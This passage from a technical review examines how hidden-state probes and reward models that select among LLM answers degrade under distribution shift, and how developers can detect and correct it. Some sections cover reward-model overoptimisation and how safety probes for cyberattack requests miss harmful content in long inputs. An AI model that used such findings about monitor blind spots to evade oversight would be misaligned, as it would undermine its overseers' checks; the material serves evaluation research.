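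new state = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers and the subspace was the first of them. Copying that number from a source state of (3, 0, 4) into a base state of (−2, 5, 1) would give (3, 5, 1). If this changes the model's answer for the base input from No to Yes, the first number controls the answer.

Counterfactual simulation replaces the last step. It copies the new program's six coordinates into 16 stored base runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce the new program's verdict. This requires 16 extra partial runs of the model per candidate, while the value probe requires no extra runs.

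The method helped predict Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, where the full-state probe's score fell from 0.761 to 0.668 but both causal predictors fell only from about 0.76 to 0.728. The value probe beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). Low dimension alone does not explain the gain, because probes on random six-dimensional subspaces reached only 0.48 to 0.61. However, the gain came mainly from recognising problems on which the verdicts were unreliable. Within a problem, all three trained predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62.

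On gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. On Qwen3-Coder, both fell below chance when they were transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. In the other direction, they only came close to matching confidence. For program correctness in a new language, neither beat the best non-causal method on either model, and on gpt-oss the value probe was significantly worse, by 0.068.

A subspace can also control the model's verdict without showing whether that verdict is right. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the subspace produced the intended answer in 91% to 95% of tests, but the value probe at those layers reached only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. The six coordinates can be the same whether a firm verdict is right or wrong. Developers therefore need to test such a subspace on labelled examples, even when copying it almost always produces the intended answer.

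### From MBPP to HumanEval

Q-Probe provides the most direct evidence that a probe can select successfully on new problems. Li and colleagues trained probes on MBPP and used them on HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems of similar difficulty in a slightly different format. With 48 candidates per problem, the contrastive probe raised Code-LLaMA-7B's pass rate from 0.24 for a random sample to 0.34.

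A perfect selector would reach 0.77, so the contrastive probe achieved 19% of the possible gain, compared with 36% on MBPP. Its lead over greedy decoding was 0.04, half its lead on MBPP. The cross-entropy probe reached 0.32 and the squared-error probe 0.29, below greedy decoding's 0.30. With five solved MBPP problems in the prompt, a single answer scored 0.33, almost as much as the contrastive probe, and using both the examples and the probe gave 0.39. Li and colleagues did not train a probe on HumanEval-style problems, so we can't tell from their results how much the shift reduced the gain.

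Other studies choose candidates with a direction computed from pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found that this direction ranked programs better than the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, later varied the prompt wording, the token position and the method of computing the direction on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed some directions from MBPP+, a version of MBPP, and used them to pick one of four candidates on HumanEval or BigCodeBench. The best wording, token position and model differed between these two benchmarks, so settings tuned on the training benchmark may be wrong for a new one.

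Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also tested whether style was the problem. Correct and incorrect programs usually differ in variable names and structure as well as in the bug, so they built pairs that differed only in one small deliberate error, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, the direction learned from these pairs separated them accurately but did not work for ranking the benchmark's own candidates. Removing irrelevant differences from the training data was not enough, perhaps because real failures involve different kinds of mistakes.

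### New words and features tied to one language

Some probes keep most of their usefulness under milder changes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list that assigned a task to each of eight names, followed by filler text and a question about one name. They used a linear probe to predict the right task from the model's hidden state. If the model's answer matched the probe's prediction, they took that as a sign that the answer was right, and if it didn't, as a sign that it was wrong.

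On six models, this score detected errors better than the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.12 AUROC under the training conditions. Without retraining, the average advantage was 0.11 with new names and tasks, 0.10 with new filler prose and 0.09 with a different amount of interference. Two changes at once reduced it to about 0.07. On OLMoE-1B-7B, where the advantage was only 0.018 under the training conditions, two simultaneous changes made the score worse than confidence, by 0.081 in one test and 0.149 in another. The task is artificial and has one-word answers, and the probe checked a single answer per question instead of choosing among several.

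A feature that looks reliable can stop working when the human language changes. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on these features with ordinary logistic regression on eight classification datasets with shifted test examples, and logistic regression did better overall. The sparse autoencoder probes might have seemed less likely to rely on accidental cues, because people can often describe what activates each feature.

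In one dataset, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the feature responded to the English phrase but not the French one, so it was relevant to the task only in the language of the training data. On two datasets, removing features that seemed irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

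### Longer inputs

Length can defeat a probe even when the relevant text stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short inputs to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. The probes differed in how they combined the scores of individual tokens:

| Method of combining token scores | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
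|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest point of a running average (linear probe) | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |

Averaging token scores can make a probe miss a short relevant passage in a long input. Suppose 20 relevant tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1. In a 60-token input the average is 0.67, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. In a 1,000-token input the average is −0.9, and the probe misses it. Taking the maximum score over short windows avoids this because extra text can't lower the highest window's score. Training on long inputs also cut the learned weighted average's miss rate to 1.3%, but it took 22 times as much compute.

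Selection differs from flagging because all candidates share the same prompt. Suppose a probe averages over the prompt and the answer, and two 200-token answers differ by 1.0 in their own average scores. Adding a 19,800-token prompt shrinks the gap to 0.01, if the token scores otherwise stay the same. Best-of-N still returns the same answer, but softmax reweighting with β = 0.1 now picks the better-scoring answer only 1.1 times as often as the other, which is almost a random choice. If the answers differ in length, their order can also change. Taking the maximum over windows does not fully solve the problem, because a longer answer has more windows and so more chances of a high score.

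### Which changes look harmless?

New vocabulary and new filler text did the least damage in these experiments, at least when each change came alone and the probe started with a clear advantage. Switching to a different collection of short Python problems did some harm, but the contrastive Q-Probe remained useful. A longer shared prompt should not harm best-of-N when the answers have equal length and the token scores do not change.

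A probe's score can stay the same when the data changes, even though a probe trained on the new data would do better. Qwen3-Coder's full-state verdict probe, trained on Java, had an AUROC of 0.740 on Java and 0.739 on C++. A probe trained on C++ reached 0.874 on C++, which is 0.135 higher than the Java probe.

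## How can the shift be detected?

The surest way to check whether a probe still works is to label some of the candidates it will have to rank. The developer samples answers to deployment prompts from the deployment generator, checks them against tests or an answer key, and compares the results with the probe's scores. Labelling requires money or compute, so developers also look for signs in unlabelled data that the data has changed, although these signs can't show whether the change makes the probe less accurate.

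### Measuring accuracy at each N

Within-problem AUROC is a good first check because it needs only a few candidates per prompt. But best-of-N can fail even when this AUROC is close to 1, as in the three-group model. The next step is therefore to plot accuracy against N.

The obvious method is to run best-of-N many times and average the results. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a more efficient one. The developer draws M candidates for a prompt, labels them, and ranks them by score from lowest (rank 1) to highest (rank M). Any n of these candidates are as good as a fresh draw of n, so one pool can stand in for every possible draw. The candidate at rank i wins a draw if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it:

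probability that rank i wins = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. With M = 5 and n = 3 there are 10 possible draws. The top candidate wins 6 of them, the next wins 3 and the middle one wins 1. Suppose the candidates at ranks 2 and 4 are correct:

| Rank | Correct? | Chance of winning, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
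|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest score) | No | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected accuracy** | | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0** |

The correct candidate scores higher in three of the six correct-incorrect pairs, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, no better or worse than chance. Accuracy still falls to zero as n grows.

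Averaging over prompts gives the full curve from one set of labels. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimator is unbiased when the true reward ranks the candidates, and the same counting argument works when a probe ranks them. When scores tie, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives each candidate the average label of its tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. The estimator can't go beyond n = M, where it depends on a single candidate per prompt.

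The labels must also be independent of the scores that picked the winner. Suppose a language-model judge scores 100 equally good answers, with random errors of standard deviation 0.1. The highest score will overstate the quality of its answer by about 0.25 on average. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proves that when a judge scores every candidate K times, an unbiased estimate from those scores alone is possible in general only if the selection rule uses fewer than K of them, which leaves at least one for evaluation.

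### Which candidates to label

When N is large, labelling candidates at random wastes most of the labels on answers that best-of-N would almost never return. If a share F of the generator's answers score below a given answer, and ties are negligible, best-of-N returns that answer N × F^(N−1) times as often as the generator writes it. This factor is the density ratio between selected and ordinary answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate best-of-N accuracy from one labelled answer per prompt. The method estimates F from a pool of unlabelled samples, so it needs no token probabilities.

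The uneven weights make each label less informative. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 labels of randomly chosen answers are equivalent to 1,000 × (2N − 1)/N² labels of selected answers, or about 234 at N = 8, 31 at N = 64 and 8 at N = 256. In a simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the expected reward widened from 0.052 at N = 8 to 0.455 at N = 256, which is too wide to be very informative on the scale used.

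They also averaged a reward model's predictions for the selected answers without correcting them with labels. At N = 256, the resulting intervals were only 0.004 wide, but the estimate was off by 0.369 and the intervals never contained the true value. On GSM8K, with a reward model scoring 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems, the selected answers' average score kept rising with N, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

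Labelling the highest-scoring candidates solves most of this problem. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 candidates for a prompt and wants the accuracy of best-of-100. In 99.6% of the possible draws of 100, the selected candidate is among the 50 with the highest scores, so labelling those 50 determines the accuracy for this pool to within half a percentage point. Labelling 50 candidates chosen at random would cover only two or three of them. The developer still needs to label some random candidates to measure the generator's ordinary accuracy and the within-problem AUROC, because the top 50 are not typical of the rest.

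### How many prompts are enough?

Only prompts with both correct and incorrect candidates can be used to measure how well the probe ranks candidates for the same prompt. If the generator solves every problem with probability 0.95, only 19% of problems will have both outcomes among four samples, compared with 88% at a probability of 0.5. Drawing 16 samples raises the 19% to 56%. In practice, errors cluster on hard problems, so the share is usually smaller.

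Jan Kirin ran into this limit in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, where a probe read the first part of each answer. Of 2,000 GSM8K problems, only 93 had both correct and incorrect answers that the test could use. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of the correct-incorrect pairs, with a 95% interval from 45% to 61%. This result is compatible with either a useless probe or a modestly useful one.

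The interval comes from repeatedly resampling questions. Resampling individual answers would make it too narrow, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. This dependence also matters when splitting data into training and test sets. In earlier work on this model, Kirin built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random. Rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test data, which inflated the results.

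A small labelled test can expose a large failure. Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers from public datasets, in which many of the wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones. When Kirin applied the probes to two closely related models without retraining, their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes trained on those models. But when Kirin used such probes to predict which of the model's own sampled answers were correct, the AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48 in a test on 16 questions. The tests on related models had not revealed that the probes would fail on a new source of answers.

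### What a probe has to beat

An accuracy figure means little without simpler selection methods for comparison. All of the following can use the same labelled candidates:

| Comparison | How it selects | What a tie with the probe would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks any candidate | The probe has no useful ranking ability |
| Majority vote | Returns the most common final answer | Agreement between samples works as well as the probe |
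| Output confidence | Picks the answer to which the generator gave the highest probability | Token probabilities are enough |
| Surface features | Uses a small classifier that sees only length and format | The probe may only be spotting unfinished or badly formatted answers |

The surface comparison weakened the evidence from one of Kirin's main results that hidden states help select correct answers. For each question in a synthetic logic task, the model wrote four answers and a probe on the hidden states chose one. On the 39 test questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only the answer's length, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it had reached the token limit chose correctly 35 times.

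The reason was that 34 of the 39 groups contained an answer with no readable conclusion, usually because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 groups, avoiding such answers was enough to guarantee a correct choice. A probe that had learned only to avoid them could fail completely if the token limit changed.

Kirin then resampled until every question had four readable answers. On 32 questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, while random choice would average 20.7. The probe's lead of 9 percentage points over the surface selector had a 95% interval from −6 to 25. If the lead stayed the same size, ruling out a tie would take roughly 90 such questions.

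Agreement between samples was also hard to improve on. Kirin tested whether an early probe, which reads only the start of an answer, could help decide which answers to trust once all four samples were finished. Adding the probe did not measurably improve a baseline that used each answer's length, its confidence, and the number of other samples that agreed with it. The probe's advantage is that it is available before the model has used compute on the full answers.

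Another useful control is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. Kirin's shuffled probes chose one of the best answers in 33% to 42% of groups, although chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find the reason. One probe trained on the real labels reached 40%, 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

### Classifiers that detect new data

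A developer can test without labels whether new candidates look different from the training ones. The simplest method is to train a domain classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict from hidden states whether a candidate comes from the training set or from deployment. The developer should measure its AUROC on prompts it has not seen, because with 4,096 input features it can perfectly separate a few thousand examples even if both groups come from the same distribution. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, and one near 1 means the groups barely overlap.

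The choice of examples determines which shift the test detects. To isolate response shift, the developer gives the same prompts to the old and new generators and compares their answers. To detect selection shift, the developer compares the training candidates with those that best-of-N returns.

The classifier's output also gives the density ratio. If p is the predicted probability that an example is new, then

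density ratio = p / (1 − p) × (number of training examples / number of new examples)

With 9,000 training examples and 1,000 new ones, an example with p = 0.4 has a ratio of 0.67 × 9 = 6. It is six times as likely in deployment as in training, even though the classifier gives it only a 0.4 probability of being new. Candidates with large ratios are the kinds that the training data hardly covers. Developers can also use the ratios to reweight the training examples, as described in "How can the probe's training be corrected?"

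A domain classifier can raise a false alarm. If a new generator's hidden states all differ from the old ones by the same vector, the classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, even though the probe's ranking is unchanged.

A more serious problem is that it can miss a harmful change. The earlier probe gives answers with restarts a low score. Suppose a new generator exactly reverses the training generator's pattern, restarting in 60% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If half of each generator's answers are correct, both restart in 35% of all answers. If nothing else has changed, the unlabelled hidden states have the same distribution, and the domain classifier has an AUROC of 0.5. The probe's within-problem AUROC, however, falls from 0.75 to 0.25. No test that uses only the candidates and their scores can detect this change.

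### Detecting shift from scores alone

When a developer can see only a reward model's scores, fewer tests are possible. LeVine and colleagues tried the energy score, which combines the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers to a prompt:

energy = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Lower scores produce higher energy, which the method uses as a sign of unfamiliar data. In the translation experiment, the energy score separated shifted from ordinary examples with an AUROC of 0.63 for translated source texts, 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.77 when both were translated. The more harmful change was also easier to detect, but even an AUROC of 0.77 is too low to judge single examples reliably.

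The energy score is a poor choice for detecting selection shift. High reward scores lower the energy, which is taken as a sign of familiarity, and best-of-N favors answers that the reward model overrates. If two answers score 3 and 1, the energy is −3.1. If the reward model overrates the better-scoring answer and gives it a 6 instead, the energy falls to −6.0 and the pair looks more familiar.

### Distance from the training data

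Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a hidden state is, relative to how much the training data varies in each direction:

distance = √((h − μ)' S⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average training hidden state and S is the covariance matrix. The earlier probe had two features, with training variances of 1 and 0.01. If both features average zero, the hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 30, because a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations from the average on the second feature.

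The uncertainty of a linear probe has nearly the same formula. If the developer fits the weights by least squares, the standard error of a candidate's score is proportional to

√(h' A⁻¹ h), where A = sum of h h' over the training examples + λI

The term λI adds a small constant to the diagonal so that A has an inverse. With 1,000 training examples and negligible λ, A has 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is then √(9/1,000) = 0.09 for (3, 0) and √(9/10) = 0.95 for (0, 3), which are the Mahalanobis distances divided by √1,000. The training data determined the first weight precisely but the second only loosely, so an error in the second is unsurprising. For logistic regression, each example's contribution to A is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of being correct.

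Selection depends on the difference between two candidates' scores, so the relevant uncertainty is the uncertainty of that difference. For example, two answers to an unusual prompt might have hidden states (1, 5) and (0, 5). Each score has an uncertainty of 1.58, which suggests that the probe is unreliable for both. But the hidden states differ by (1, 0), and the difference in scores has an uncertainty of only 0.03, because the uncertain second weight affects both scores equally. Measuring each candidate's uncertainty separately can therefore exaggerate the harm from a prompt shift.

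Mahalanobis distance can miss a large change in one direction when the hidden states have many dimensions. If they have 4,096 dimensions and follow a normal distribution, the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. Moving a candidate by ten standard deviations in one direction adds only about 100 to the squared distance, which is close to its normal variation. A developer can instead measure distance along a few chosen directions, but may leave out the one that changed. Neither distance nor probe uncertainty would detect the generator that restarts in its correct answers, because its hidden states are ordinary and only their relation to correctness has changed.

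*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method. SIFT uses hidden states to classify whether a model's written reasoning actually produced its answer, a property called faithfulness. It estimates how common each example's features are in the training data, and gives no judgment on the examples with the least common features. The error rate was 6.3% on the 25% of examples with the most typical features, compared with 32.1% on all examples.

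The published error rates at each level of coverage also give the error rate within each band:

| Examples, from most to least typical | Error rate |
|---|---|
| First 25% | 6% |
| Next 20% | 38% |
| Next 20% | 45% |
| Next 20% | 52% |
| Last 15% | 24% |

SIFT made errors more often as the examples became less typical, except in the most unusual group, where it made fewer errors than in any other group but the most typical. Unfamiliar features are therefore a useful warning on average, although the most unfamiliar examples aren't always the least reliable. The experiment concerns faithfulness, and the signal might be weaker or stronger for correctness.

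*From Curiosity to Caution* uses another novelty signal, the error of a small network that predicts a reward model's features. It subtracts this error from the score, a remedy covered in "How can the selection rule limit the damage?"

### Disagreement between probes

A developer can also train several probes and see where they disagree. The probes should give similar scores to candidates like those in the training data, but may score unfamiliar ones differently. When the probes are used to choose a candidate, the developer should compare their rankings or top choices rather than their raw scores.

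To get linear probes that differ from one another, the developer needs to vary the training data, for example by resampling the prompts with replacement. Changing only the random seed is usually not enough, because logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which every seed reaches if training runs to completion. The spread of scores across the resampled probes approximates the uncertainty given by the formula above. Resampling also works for larger scorers, for which no simple formula exists.

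Agreement between probes doesn't show that they are right. If every resampled training set contains the same misleading cue, all the probes learn it and agree with high confidence on the same wrong answers. In the restart example, an ensemble would rank the reversed generator's answers in the same wrong order, with no unusual disagreement among its probes.

### Separating noise from shift

Scores and verdicts also vary without a shift. Mohammad and colleagues tested six faithfulness detectors on pairs of texts that should receive the same verdict, such as an original and its paraphrase or translation. They then retrained each detector with four random seeds to measure how often its verdict changed on unaltered text. They conclude that over 80% of the instability comes from what they call sampling stochasticity, and under 20% from distribution shift.

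Their own figures support that conclusion for only one of the six detectors:

| Detector | Verdicts that changed | Part attributed to seeds | Seeds' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-consistency | 28.2% | 23.2% | 82% |
| Biasing-features | 31.0% | 9.3% | 30% |
| Counterfactual intervention | 28.0% | 8.4% | 30% |
| Hidden-state probe | 25.0% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Instance-level | 27.0% | 8.1% | 30% |
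| SIFT | 10.2% | 2.8% | 27% |

For the hidden-state probe, the closest match to the scorers used in best-of-N, shift accounts for 70% of the changes. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when the language changed, but moved by only about 0.008 when the probe was retrained with different seeds. The remaining 30% is doubtful because four separate detectors have exactly the same share, which would be an unlikely coincidence, and because the probe is a logistic regression, which should hardly depend on the seed. The "sampling" in the paper's conclusion refers to retraining the detectors, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary when a generator writes new answers.

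Repeating training runs helps distinguish the effect of distribution shift from chance. Suppose a probe trained on old data selects correctly 43% of the time on a new task, and a probe trained on that task reaches 46%. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance. Averaging ten runs of each probe reduces the standard error to 0.9 points. Averaging the scores of several probes can also make selection more stable, but it can't remove an error that they all share.

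For a probe already in use, training noise matters less than variation in the choice of prompts and candidates. The developer can estimate this variation by randomly splitting the old data in half, keeping each prompt's candidates together, and running every test as if one half were new. Repeating the split many times gives the range of results to expect when nothing has changed.

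## How can the probe's training be corrected?

If a probe misranks new candidates, a developer can label some of them and retrain the probe, reweight the old labeled examples, or choose training data and penalties that make the probe rely less on patterns specific to one generator. Each remedy depends on a different assumption about what has changed.

### Retraining on new candidates

The most direct remedy is to sample answers from the new generator, label them and refit the probe. This works even when a cue has reversed its meaning, because the probe learns the new relation from the new labels. The main drawback is having to label the answers.

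The contrastive Q-Probe needed only 50 MBPP training prompts to reach a pass rate of about 0.40. But Li and colleagues used 200 programs per prompt when they analysed their training prompts, and at that rate 50 prompts yield 10,000 labels. For code, test suites can produce that many labels cheaply, but human grading would be expensive. In the preference experiment, a linear probe's results levelled off at about 40,000 of the 200,000 available pairs. Probes with two or three layers overfitted and did worse.

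For SWIFT, Guo and colleagues labelled 48,000 answers per generator and dataset (eight answers to each of 6,000 problems), and accuracy was still rising at that size. A scorer that used only four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers had almost the same average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks as one that used all of them (74.5% against 74.6%), with about an eighth of the parameters. A scorer with fewer parameters should need fewer labels, but this comparison did not test that.

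Retraining also works across model families. Li and Zhu ran their main HSRM experiments on Qwen3 models, then trained new scorers on candidates from three Llama models. On GSM8K with eight candidates per problem, these scorers reached 48.4%, 81.1% and 88.3% for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, compared with 40.3%, 75.1% and 85.2% for a text-based scorer trained on the same candidates.

Old labels can stay useful when the generator changes, even if the probe reads the generator's own hidden states. The labels apply to the text of the old answers, so the new model can read those answers and produce hidden states for training the probe. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives some evidence that this works. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B detected invented entities about equally well whether its training texts came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs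 within 0.02 of each other. Using another model's texts might hurt performance more when the probe chooses among answers to one prompt, which is a different task.

Careless labelling can undo the benefit of retraining. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with a classifier that uses ten visible features, such as length and format. With answers labelled by keyword overlap, the two performed about equally well (AUROCs of 0.856 for the probes and 0.870 for the classifier). Two language-model judges then relabelled the answers, and the share labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. On the new labels, the AUROCs for a 4-billion-parameter model were 0.818 for the probe and 0.947 for the classifier. A probe retrained on keyword labels can learn the labelling rule's mistakes and still pass a test that uses the same rule.

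### Adding the answers that selection returns

High-scoring candidates are worth labelling for training as well as for testing. In the three-group model with e = 0.001, a random sample of 500 candidates has only about a 40% chance of including an overrated wrong answer. If the developer instead runs best-of-100 on 500 prompts and labels the winners, about 48 will be overrated wrong answers.

The developer should add both correct and wrong winners to the training data. If only wrong winners were added, the probe would learn to treat every feature that raises the score as a sign of error. Including correct answers with similar scores forces the probe to learn what separates them from the wrong ones.

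The retrained probe will overrate different answers, so the developer may have to select, label and retrain again. Developers of reward models have long used this loop. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues collected responses from their current best model, had people label them and trained a new reward model on the labelled responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that the cost of training reward models grows linearly with the number of rounds.

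The loop can reasonably stop once accuracy at the intended N no longer improves on held-out prompts. It can stall earlier if no linear function separates the overrated answers from correct ones, because each round then lowers the scores of some wrong answers and raises the scores of others.

### Reweighting the old labels

Importance weighting needs no new labels. It trains on the old examples but counts each one in proportion to its density ratio w, which a domain classifier can estimate:

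weighted loss = average over old examples of w × loss

This makes the old data resemble the new generator's output. It helps most when the probe is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere and has to compromise. Suppose a probe sees only an answer's length. For both generators, 20% of short answers are correct, 60% of medium ones and 30% of long ones. The old generator writes these lengths in shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the new one in shares of 5%, 45% and 50%. The weights are therefore 0.11, 1 and 5. With lengths coded 0, 1 and 2, a straight line fitted by squared error gives these results on the new generator:

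| Training | Slope | One random answer | Best of 4 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels, unweighted | +0.18 | 43% | 32% | 30% |
| Old labels, weighted | −0.15 | 43% | 51% | 20% |

Weighting reverses the slope and raises success at N = 4 from 32% to 51%, but it does harm at N = 100. Short answers got little weight in training because the new generator rarely writes them, yet 100 samples almost always include one, and best-of-100 now returns it. Weights based on a generator's ordinary output may therefore be wrong for the answers that selection returns.

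Weighted training assumes that only the inputs have shifted and that the same features still imply the same chance of being correct. The generator that exactly reverses the restart pattern breaks this assumption. Its features have the same distribution as in the training data, so every weight is 1 and weighted training produces the same bad probe as unweighted training.

For complete texts, the assumption is safe when tests decide correctness, because a program passes or fails regardless of which model wrote it. But the probability ratios for complete texts are extreme. If the new generator gives each of an answer's 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the answer's ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

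### How much the weights cost

Uneven weights leave a few examples to do most of the work. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

If old and new features both follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and their means are a standardised distance d apart, the effective sample size of n old labels is about n × exp(−d²). The table applies this formula to n = 10,000. It also gives the AUROC of an ideal domain classifier and the effect of replacing each weight with its square root.

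| d | Domain classifier's AUROC | Effective labels | Effective labels, square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 3,679 | 7,788 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 183 | 3,679 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 1,054 |

This loss is severe for hidden states because small shifts in many directions add up. If each of 4,096 independent features shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations, d is 3.2 and the formula gives less than one effective label. The weights depend on all of these features, even though most may be unrelated to correctness. The developer can compute the ratio from a few directions, such as the six that Campos and colleagues found by intervention, but this ignores shifts in other directions.

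Taking square roots is one case of flattening, which raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In the normal example, taking square roots trains the probe for a distribution halfway between the old and new ones, so it keeps more data but corrects less of the shift.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies importance weighting to reward models. As reinforcement learning trains a generator to raise the reward model's score, the generator's answers drift away from the ones that people labelled. The method periodically retrains the reward model on the original labelled pairs, weighting each pair by the ratio of the current generator's probability of writing both answers to the original generator's. Both generators' token probabilities are known, so the method doesn't have to estimate this ratio.

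Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest weight. For a reward model of fixed complexity, it is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping the same guarantee takes four times as many labels. They report significantly better results than standard methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Their generator started as the model that wrote the labelled answers, and a penalty kept it close to that model. A generator from another company could differ far more from the model that wrote the labelled answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well weighting would work there.

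Another approach uses unlabelled answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the current generator's responses during training and reports faster learning. Domain-invariant features have the same distribution for old and new answers, which limits accuracy when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets. If 30% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones are correct, any accept-or-reject rule based on perfectly matched features accepts the same share of both. Its error rates on the old and new answers must then add up to at least 30%.

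### Training on several generators

A developer who expects to change generators again can train one probe on answers from several generators, all read by the same reader model. If the three generators in the earlier restart example contribute equally, restarts appear in 23% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones, so the probe learns to give restarts little weight. This helps protect the probe from being misled by restarts in a fourth generator's answers, but makes it less accurate on the generator whose restarts did signal errors.

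The largest test of this idea used a fine-tuned language model instead of a probe. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether answers from eight generators were correct. They compared it with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one generator's answers, using the same total number of labels. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the shared model's predictions were 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. For every generator, the shared model did better than the copy trained on that generator.

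The shared model was trained on eight times as many examples as each specialist, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety. A team with a fixed labelling budget for eight generators would still have done better with one shared model. On answers from Qwen3-32B, which supplied no training data, the shared model had a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence.

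Xiao and colleagues found that the model transferred less well to new datasets. After recalibration with 5% of the new dataset's labels, it matched the accuracy and calibration of a model trained on that dataset. This kind of recalibration adjusts the probabilities but hardly changes the order of the scores, so it would do little for best-of-N. In their MMLU tests, it left the AUROC unchanged for both generators with tabulated results. These AUROCs are also pooled across questions, not computed within each question.

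Pooling answers from several generators lets a probe score well by recognising which generator wrote an answer. If one generator is right 80% of the time and another 20%, and both supply equal numbers of answers, a probe that recognises only the better generator's style has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but it can't rank either generator's own candidates. Training the probe by comparing correct and wrong answers from the same generator to the same prompt removes this incentive. This method can't use a generator's answers to a prompt if they are all correct or all wrong.

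Training a probe to compare pairs of samples isn't always better than training it on separate labels. When Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on MATH, its average accuracy was 57.0% with a pairwise loss and 57.5% with cross-entropy.

### Keeping the features general

Training can also discourage a scorer from relying on details of its training data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, addressed a problem that arises when developers fine-tune a whole language model as a reward model. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort features that the model learned from much broader data. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original text-generation layer beside the scoring layer and trains both on the same hidden states:

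total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

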